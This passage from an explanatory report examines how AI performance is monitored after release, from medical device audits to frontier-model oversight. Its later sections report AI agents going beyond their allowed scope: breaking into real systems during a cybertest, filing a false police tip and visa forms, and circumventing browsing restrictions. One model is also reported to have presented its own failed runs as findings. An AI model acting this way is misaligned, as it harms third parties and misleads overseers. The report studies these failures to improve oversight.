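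Checking for disagreement between models also misses mistakes that all the models make. Fang and colleagues found that their system tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that resemble bleeding. Radiologists find these cases hard too, so the system tends to fail when they most need its help.

### How rarely anyone checks

Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large report on how an approved AI device for eye disease performed after release. The United States has had little to audit. A database covering 107 million patients recorded only 3,440 AI eye screenings from 2019 to 2023. If advanced disease was as common in those screenings as in the Indian sample, about 127 would have involved it, fewer than in the Indian sample.

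The shortage extends well beyond eye disease. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after release in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA. That figure is only a rough guide to how many companies check their products, since some may not carry out their plans and others may monitor without a plan on file. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reports that of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had let onto the market by December 2025, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or return visits to the hospital.

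Reports of harm are rare as well. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had any reported adverse event and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that fewer of their failures are reported, since a missed diagnosis can easily go unnoticed in a way that a broken pump does not.

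The reports that do arrive are often of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. Many entries were missing, and others were vague or misleading. The database had no information on whether a program was used on patients unlike those in its training data, which the study describes as one of the main risks.

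### The dispute over who should monitor

American rules require manufacturers to handle complaints and report serious problems, but the FDA has mostly recommended, not required, that they measure accuracy in use. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes a draft guidance document as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", but such guidance is not binding.

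Manufacturers can also get future updates approved in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company describes in a predetermined change control plan the changes it intends to make and the performance the device must keep, and then does not need a new application for each change. The plan covers changes the company makes to its software, so it would not cover a clinic's new camera.

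In 2025 the FDA requested public comment on what people measure, which data they use, and what result should trigger a closer look. The agency stressed that it was not proposing new policy. MedTech Dive counted more than 100 replies by the December deadline, and they divided largely according to who would have to do the work.

Manufacturers wanted no new requirements. AdvaMed, their largest trade group, argued that existing quality rules provide for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes another group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which listed existing duties such as gathering feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already analyze device logs and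 complaints.

Most of these duties begin when somebody notices a problem. None of them involves checking a random sample of negative results, which is how the Indian audit found what the software missed.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also suggested that "locked" programs, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after release. The Scottish mammography program is a counterexample, since it raised far more false alarms after the X-ray machines were upgraded. The association is more convincing when it argues that programs that keep learning in use need additional checks, because they can drift for the same reasons as locked ones and for additional reasons.

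Hospitals agreed that someone should monitor the software but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that hospitals cannot examine how most programs work and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. It asked for monitoring requirements that increase with a device's risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, and for an adverse event form with more choices than malfunction, injury or death. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not doctors, to be responsible.

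Patients asked to be told when AI is involved in their care and when that AI changes. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, wanted monitoring to also count extra visits, extra tests and confusion. Such a count would have included the Thai patients who had to travel to a specialist because of a dim photograph, but the software's sensitivity would not have reflected their trips.

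The arithmetic supports the hospitals on how long it takes to collect enough cases. A hospital that screens 1,000 people a year at 5% prevalence sees 50 with the disease, so it would need almost three years to collect the 139 cases required for a single rough estimate. A manufacturer with 100 such customers could collect them in about ten days. But the manufacturer cannot do the checking alone, because the hospitals hold the photographs and the patients' later diagnoses and know when they have replaced a camera. The manufacturer also has an interest in the result. The Indian audit worked because the developer and the hospitals cooperated, but its findings would have been more convincing if an independent group had chosen the cases.

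Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to build monitoring tools into a product before hospitals can use it, with an outside body such as the American College of Radiology overseeing the results.

### Hospital practice and the FDA's next steps

Some large hospitals already monitor their AI programs without waiting for a rule that requires it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at Stanford Health Care, which tracks whether each program runs properly, including after changes to the hospital's other computer systems; whether its output stays accurate as medical practice changes; and whether it still benefits patients and staff. Under this system, the slow connections in Thailand would have counted as a failure to run properly, and the needless trips to specialists as a failure to benefit patients,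 even with accurate grading.

Each program at Stanford has a plan that names the measurements, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do, which can include withdrawing the program. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost would be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources, the ones the hospital association worried about.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or images), and again asked about monitoring after release. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Meanwhile, the agency has relaxed its oversight of programs whose recommendations a clinician can review independently, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That policy relies on clinicians to catch the program's mistakes, but doctors reading ECGs and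 mammograms have caught such mistakes only some of the time.

In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, announced that the FDA had hired the organization to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on December 3. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. Neither the contract nor the network requires manufacturers or hospitals to measure anything.

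## Test scores and real use of general-purpose models

The diagnostic programs in the earlier sections each do one job on one kind of input. A general-purpose language model can answer a medical question, plan an experiment or write software. Companies usually describe its ability with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way to grade the answers. These models also tend to do worse in use than in tests, though how much worse depends heavily on the task and the user.

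### The model alone and the person using it

Bean and colleagues ran a randomized study in which members of the public used language models to judge medical scenarios. The models did far better alone than the people who used them. A company that had tested only the models would have been much too optimistic about its users' results. The study used older models than people use now, so it is a poor guide to what current models know. It is more relevant to how people and models communicate, which may not improve just because the models know more medicine.

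A model that can answer correctly may still leave a user with the wrong answer if the user omits an important symptom or doesn't recognize the right suggestion in the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right in 95% of cases when it has the important facts and never right without them. If users mention those facts 70% of the time and accept a right answer 70% of the time, they end up with the right answer in about 47% of cases (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7). Making the model always right when it has the facts would raise this only to 49%, while having it ask enough questions to get the facts 90% of the time would raise it to 60%.

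Radiologists who dismissed correct marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software also failed to recognize a right answer. The problem of users leaving out symptoms is newer, since an ECG program receives the whole tracing, whatever the doctor considers important. The closest parallel is the dim photographs taken in Thai clinics, but the eye-screening software rejected those, whereas a language model may answer an incomplete question anyway.

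Doctors don't reliably do better with a model than the model does alone, even though they should be better at choosing which facts to mention. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarizes three randomized trials. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors with a model did not clearly beat the model alone in either of the last two trials.

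The two later results are more encouraging than the first, but the trials used different tasks, so they do not show that doctors have learned to use these models better.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a language model gives doctors a wrong answer. They built CORA, a program that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and has a language model write an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

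The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and one got worse. The study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying all of its answers. The readers in 1983 who saw the Veterans Administration program's ECG reports would also have done better by copying the program's answers.

The counts also show how much the doctors gained when CORA was right and lost when it was wrong.

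| | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctors right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

Wrong answers lowered the doctors' accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with nine in Tsai's trial of ECG residents. In both studies the wrong advice came from the program's own mistakes, which tend to occur on difficult cases. Other experimenters, such as Novotny with ECGs and Dratsch with mammograms, planted the errors. This gives them more wrong answers to study, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

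The larger loss is a little surprising, because Chanda's doctors had already committed to an answer. The South Carolina radiologists in the same position hardly ever changed their ratings. Perhaps a written answer with sources is more persuasive than a mark on an image. But the doctors and the questions were also different, and 92 decisions is a small sample. Tsai's trial had a better comparison for this purpose because it included readings without the computer's report. Chanda's had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, and some people change their minds anyway. Going by the counts, there were six cases in which a doctor abandoned a correct answer that CORA had agreed with.

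Citations seem to have strongly influenced whether doctors accepted CORA's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did.

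A doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read the source it cites more generously, so the rating could be a result of the doctor's trust as well as a cause of it. Researchers could find out whether citations change doctors' minds by showing different doctors the same wrong answer and randomly choosing who sees a citation.

Explanations are not a dependable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. An ordinary ECG printout gives a doctor little to check except the tracing itself. A language model can also supply reasons and references, which can mislead even when the references are real.

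### A safety net in Nairobi

A language model helped clinicians in ordinary practice at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each visit's record as the clinician filled it in. The tool showed a green mark if the model found no problem, a yellow bell for advice the clinician could ignore, and a red alert that the clinician had to read before continuing the visit.

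Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and independent doctors looked for errors in the records. The last two columns show approximate error rates, calculated from the paper's figures for the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits per error avoided.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
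|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These are useful gains for a cheap check that runs in the background, although about half of the visits still had a treatment error. The starting error rates were high, so the model had many errors to correct, and it might help specialists much less.

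The reference standard probably favored the tool somewhat, because the reviewing doctors had only the written record and AI Consult prompted clinicians to complete it. If a clinician asked about a symptom without recording it, the reviewers could have counted an error that the tool would have prevented by improving the record rather than the care. This may help explain why the largest reduction was in history-taking. It is less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, because a drug is either on the record or not.

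The effect on patients is uncertain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way.

Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI or Penda, also used language models to check the records for errors. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors' ratings showed a 13% reduction. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the doctors missed, or its criteria for a good record may have been similar to GPT-4o's. Grading by a model is much cheaper than grading by doctors, but in this study it would have given a more favorable result.

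An earlier version of the tool shows how much depends on the way people use a model. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but they did find many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice. (With no unsafe answers in about 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.)

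Penda then made the checks automatic and had to decide when to show the results. It considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the history, so Penda relaxed that standard. The tool's effect grew after managers began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, though neither the encouragement nor these design choices would have affected GPT-4o's score on a medical benchmark.

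The share of visits in the AI group that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, possibly because clinicians were learning. They may have become better at their work, or just better at writing records that didn't trigger the alert. As with colonoscopy software, only a test without the tool could show whether their own skill had changed.

### Open-ended work

The Nairobi tool checked a record that a person had written. Companies increasingly want models to do a whole piece of work, which may have no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI tested models on such work, using tasks from its own offices.

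Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, in October. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its staff.

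The second round included newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The table compares the leading models' results with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Benchmark index | Share of Epoch's standard met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 169 | 65% |
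| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Roughly the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In November the two leading models scored about the same on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. If the two rounds were graded the same way, OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one on the benchmarks but not on Epoch's tasks.

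The 17-point gap is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 11 tasks. A few on which one model did very well and the other very badly could account for most of it. The tasks also come from one organization with its own preferences, and another employer might rank the models differently. That possibility is another reason not to choose a model by its index score alone.

A model that meets 65% of the standard has done less than 65% of the job, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so a manager who read only the summary would have been misled.

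Epoch's test may also understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do leaves a harder set, so here the spectrum effect lowers the models' scores instead of raising them.

Many benchmarks overstate what models can do in real use. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three that use realistic digital work, including GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. They expect models to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks improve. But they argue that even high scores would not show that a model can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

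The same model can score very differently on the two benchmarks. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.6% on GDPval, according to Mercor. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found the model's work at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Neither figure measures the model's true ability. The index's freelance projects include animation, architecture and three-dimensional design, which are quite unlike most office work. Scores on the index are also rising quickly, from 2.5% for the best system when it first appeared.

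Developers of medical programs knew what the programs were supposed to report, even when experts disagreed about whether an ECG showed a heart attack. Users keep giving language models new kinds of work, however, so nobody can list all the tasks and draw a random sample from them. Calculating sensitivity and specificity also requires answers that can be counted as right or wrong, and a research plan can be wrong in ways that nobody thought to include in the grading criteria.

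### Questions that may be in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, so a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions and answers in training. Its score would then partly measure memory. Developers can also train a model on tasks very similar to the benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a student for an exam.

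Diagnostic software can have the same problem, but the developer usually has a list of the patients in the training data, so researchers can exclude those patients from the test, as they did with Queen of Hearts. A hospital or company that buys access to a language model generally cannot exclude the model's training data from its tests in this way.

One solution is to write questions about things that happened after training ended. Chanda and colleagues tested GPT-5 on public dermatology questions and on new questions based on case reports published in 2025 or later. It answered 92.7% of the public questions correctly and 77.1% of the new ones. The score of a weaker model, Gemma 3, fell from 76.9% to 37.5%.

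Memorization alone cannot explain these drops. The public questions were multiple choice, while the new ones required the model to write its own answer, which is harder because it cannot guess from a list. Published case reports also tend to describe unusual patients. CORA's search improved GPT-5's score by 0.3 points on the public questions and by 3.4 on the new ones. This is consistent with the models already knowing the public material, but a model that is right 93% of the time also has less room to improve.

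Both sets of scores cover fewer than half of the questions, because the researchers kept only those for which the search had found enough evidence. Similarly, the eye-screening software did not grade unclear photographs. Limiting the questions this way allows a fair comparison of the models with and without the search, but a doctor may well need help with the other questions too.

Another solution is to keep some tasks private. Mercor compared models' scores on the public version of GDPval with their scores on its own extended set.

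| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five models scored lower on Mercor's set than on the public tasks, possibly because Mercor's tasks are harder. But greater difficulty would not obviously move Fable 5 from last place to first. The other four models may have benefited more from training on the public tasks or similar ones. Or Mercor's tasks may happen to suit Fable 5, which the leaderboard alone cannot rule out. In either case, a buyer who relied on the public scores would have rejected the model that did best on the tasks less likely to have been in its training data.

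## Monitoring frontier models after release

A hospital that audits its eye-screening software knows what the software is for, keeps the photographs, and can ask a specialist for the right answer. The developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) has far more cases to examine, but often doesn't know what an answer was for, may not be allowed to read the conversation, and has no specialist's grade to compare the answer with.

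In March 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. NIST called monitoring after release "a crucial practice", but participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against.

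### What developers do now

Developers analyze how people use their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a tool called Clio that reports patterns across many conversations without showing individual ones. Such a tool could show that many people ask about chest pain, but not how many of them got bad advice. Rao and colleagues note that it cannot show why someone made a request or what happened outside the chat. When another company builds a product on a model, the model's developer may not learn how people use the product unless that company shares the information.

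Developers also publish reports about problems. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model, a risk report every three to six months, and separate accounts of particular incidents. Outside groups, including the OECD and the Partnership on AI, keep public databases of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria. One workshop participant complained that these databases depend heavily on news coverage. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a collection, for the same reason the FDA could not calculate one from its defibrillator reports.

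In a staged release, a developer gives a change to some users first and watches for problems. If those users are chosen at random, this is a randomized trial. Suppose users complain about 1% of answers and a fault raises that to 1.1%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 163,000 answers in each group, which a popular service can collect quickly. But users can only complain about errors they notice.

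Outside testers sometimes find behavior that ordinary use would rarely reveal. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. The nine-in-43 rate therefore does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, just as the share of cancers in an enriched test set does not show how common cancer is in ordinary practice.

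### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to gather information after release, such as from user feedback, and to give outside evaluators access.

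California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

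Neither law sets a maximum error rate or requires developers to check a random sample of answers. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that searches less thoroughly may have less to report. Medical device makers' complaint-handling duties have the same weakness.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The White House issued a demand to AI companies in October, after Anthropic reported that its models had acted on government websites without permission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a White House task force told the companies to immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by AI agents (models that act by themselves, for example by using websites) and called this "not optional". *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*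 (IANS, 2026) describes the demand as a directive for companies to secure their systems. Companies can disclose only the behavior they have found, and two of Anthropic's reports show how long finding it can take.

### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, Claude's users began to report worse answers. The models had not changed, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run them.

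The longest-lasting fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, reports that it affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers made the fault more common, and two days later it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

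The other two faults affected how the models chose words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and picks from the likely ones. One fault occasionally gave a high probability to characters that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. An old workaround had hidden that fault until engineers deleted the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause. The fault was hard to study because it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

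InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that complaints about Claude's performance at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The faults may also have been too small for a benchmark to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and misrouting a question lowers the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points. The score would fall by less than 0.1 points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted and by 1.6 points if 16% were, both within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the test questions did not pass through the faulty routing, the score would not fall at all. The Scottish researchers found the effect of an upgrade by plotting each X-ray machine separately, and comparing groups of servers might have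 revealed the routing fault in the same way.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation because engineers could see few conversations beyond those users had submitted as feedback. The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent system changes, so nobody immediately linked the surge in complaints on August 29 to that day's change. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an early notice that put the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests at "a small percentage", which was true for most of the month but not at the peak. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

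In the spring of 2026, users were again the first to notice a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the causes, which this time were three changes to Claude Code and related products.

| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Wrong characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
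| Most likely word dropped | August 25, 2025 | September 4–12 | 10–18 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The longest-lasting change was Anthropic's deliberate reduction in how much the model reasoned. In tests, the company had found that less reasoning made answers slightly worse but much faster. It thought this was a good trade, but many users disagreed. Better tests could not have settled that disagreement, just as accuracy figures cannot determine how many false alarms a mammography service should accept.

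The other two changes got past the company's checks. The fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning passed human and automated reviews. Unrelated experiments hid it from staff, not all of whom were using the same version as customers. The instruction to be brief showed no sign of harm in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

The 2025 remedy would probably not have prevented these problems, because the faults were in the product around the model, not in the servers that run it. Anthropic now promises to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad tests on every change to the tool's standing instructions, and introduce risky changes gradually.

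### A false tip to the police

Users can complain about a bad answer, but people outside the conversation may not know that a model has affected them. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

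Anthropic found the submission about two months later (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). It told the police on October 7 (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The harm was small because nobody had forwarded it to investigators, not because of Anthropic's monitoring.

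Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and other cases into four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach protected or paid data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Cross reports that the forms included 20 incomplete visa applications, which agents sent to the State Department in May and August after practice websites failed to load. Anthropic described most of the behavior as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

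Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld most of the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check the judgment in most cases. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains its models.

All of this happened in the company's own tests and internal use, so customer privacy does not explain the delay. A similar action taken for a customer could take longer to find.

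### Defining tasks and errors

The goals for defibrillator software set a separate standard for each class of heart rhythm. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent would be a list of common tasks and the serious errors specific to each, such as an invented citation in a legal brief or a missed drug interaction in a patient's record. Experts in each field would have to write the criteria and keep them up to date. This would take a lot of their time, but a large developer could afford to pay them for it.

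Coverage is a harder problem than cost. Rao and colleagues found that people often did not know what to monitor, and that separate measures for each use made shared tools difficult to build. Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people target it. If a regulator counted invented citations, a developer could lower the count by training its model to cite fewer sources, leaving users with fewer sources to check.

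Some errors can be defined without a list of jobs. An agent should not send the police false information, whatever its task. The four kinds of behavior in Anthropic's report could start a list of actions forbidden across many tasks. Judging even these requires some context, because a customer may want an agent to submit a visa form. The list would also not cover ordinary wrong answers, which are probably far more common.

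### Random audits

An audit like the one in India would draw conversations at random, including ones nobody complained about, and ask experts to grade them. Suppose three experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 conversations, at $100 an hour. The audit would cost $100,000 and measure an error rate near 10% to within about two percentage points. A large developer could afford to do this for dozens of jobs.

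Reading the conversations is harder to arrange. Users might give permission, but those who agree may have less sensitive conversations than those who refuse. Sharing records with an independent auditor is harder still, because the records may contain personal data or be covered by promises to business customers. A model could grade the conversations without anyone reading them, but in the Nairobi clinics GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit than doctors' grades did.

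Many answers also have no reference standard. An expert can quickly check whether a court case exists, but may need days to judge a research plan, and another expert may disagree. An audit could begin with tasks whose answers are easy to check, as long as nobody treats the result as the model's accuracy on other tasks.

Random samples are also a poor way to find rare events. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, but it missed some relevant records. Staff noticed those records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth case, from January.

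The company then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records (1.9%) that the filter flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but it does not show how many cases such a search would miss. A search that caught only half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Those four may also have been easier to find because the company already knew what they looked like. Experts could check a random sample of the 472 million records that the first pass cleared, but if they read 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or about 472,000 records. Random audits can therefore measure common errors, but finding rare, serious actions requires an automated search of every record.

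### Outcome records that the developer does not control

Cancer registries recorded diagnoses independently of the software's manufacturer, so American researchers could count the cancers that mammography missed. A similar method could work for models in fields that already keep good records. Software projects, for example, record when someone undoes a change, so researchers could compare how often people undo code changes from different model versions. In other fields, an independent body would need permanent staff and agreements with many institutions, which would cost much more than an audit.

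The main obstacle is that an outcome record rarely shows whether anyone used a model. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files for almost 12 weeks, but apparently nothing in it made them suspect an AI model. Employers may not know whether their staff used a model either, because some staff use personal accounts at work. Agents could carry an identifier that websites record, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the time and details of an agent's activity could help others identify its user.

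Outcomes can also take so long to appear that the model is no longer in service. A developer might have already replaced a version by the time a registry shows that it gave harmful advice. That finding would come too late for the people affected, but it would still help researchers judge how well earlier test results had predicted harm.

### Testing again after every change

The easiest practice to transfer is for the developer or a large customer to keep a fixed set of tasks with known answers and run them after each change. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67% takes nearly 3,800 answers from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same questions. At ten cents an answer, that would cost less than $400 per version, plus grading. Customers with only 100 tasks could detect a collapse but not a gradual decline, as in the Moscow mammography project.

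The tests have to cover the whole product. Anthropic's six faults and changes involved servers, word selection, default settings, stored reasoning and standing instructions, and none required a new model. A developer that retested only when it released a new model would have missed them all. Customers also need to know when something has changed, and ideally they could keep the old version while they test the new one. Developers may resist keeping old versions available, because each one uses computing power and staff time.

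The testers also have to keep the questions out of training data and add new ones as people find new uses for the model.

### People's performance with and without a model

The Nairobi study at Penda Health is a good example of how to measure people and a model together. Developers can easily randomize features in their own products, but they usually see only the conversation. To learn whether a person made a better decision afterward, they need a clinic, law firm or school that will take part and share its records.

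Such studies cost more and take longer than retesting a model. One workshop participant told NIST that approval could take months even for studies exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. The model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Some findings should outlast the model, though, such as Penda's discovery that clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

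Automatic surveys are a cheap alternative, but workshop participants expected most people to ignore them and unhappy users to answer more often than satisfied ones. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

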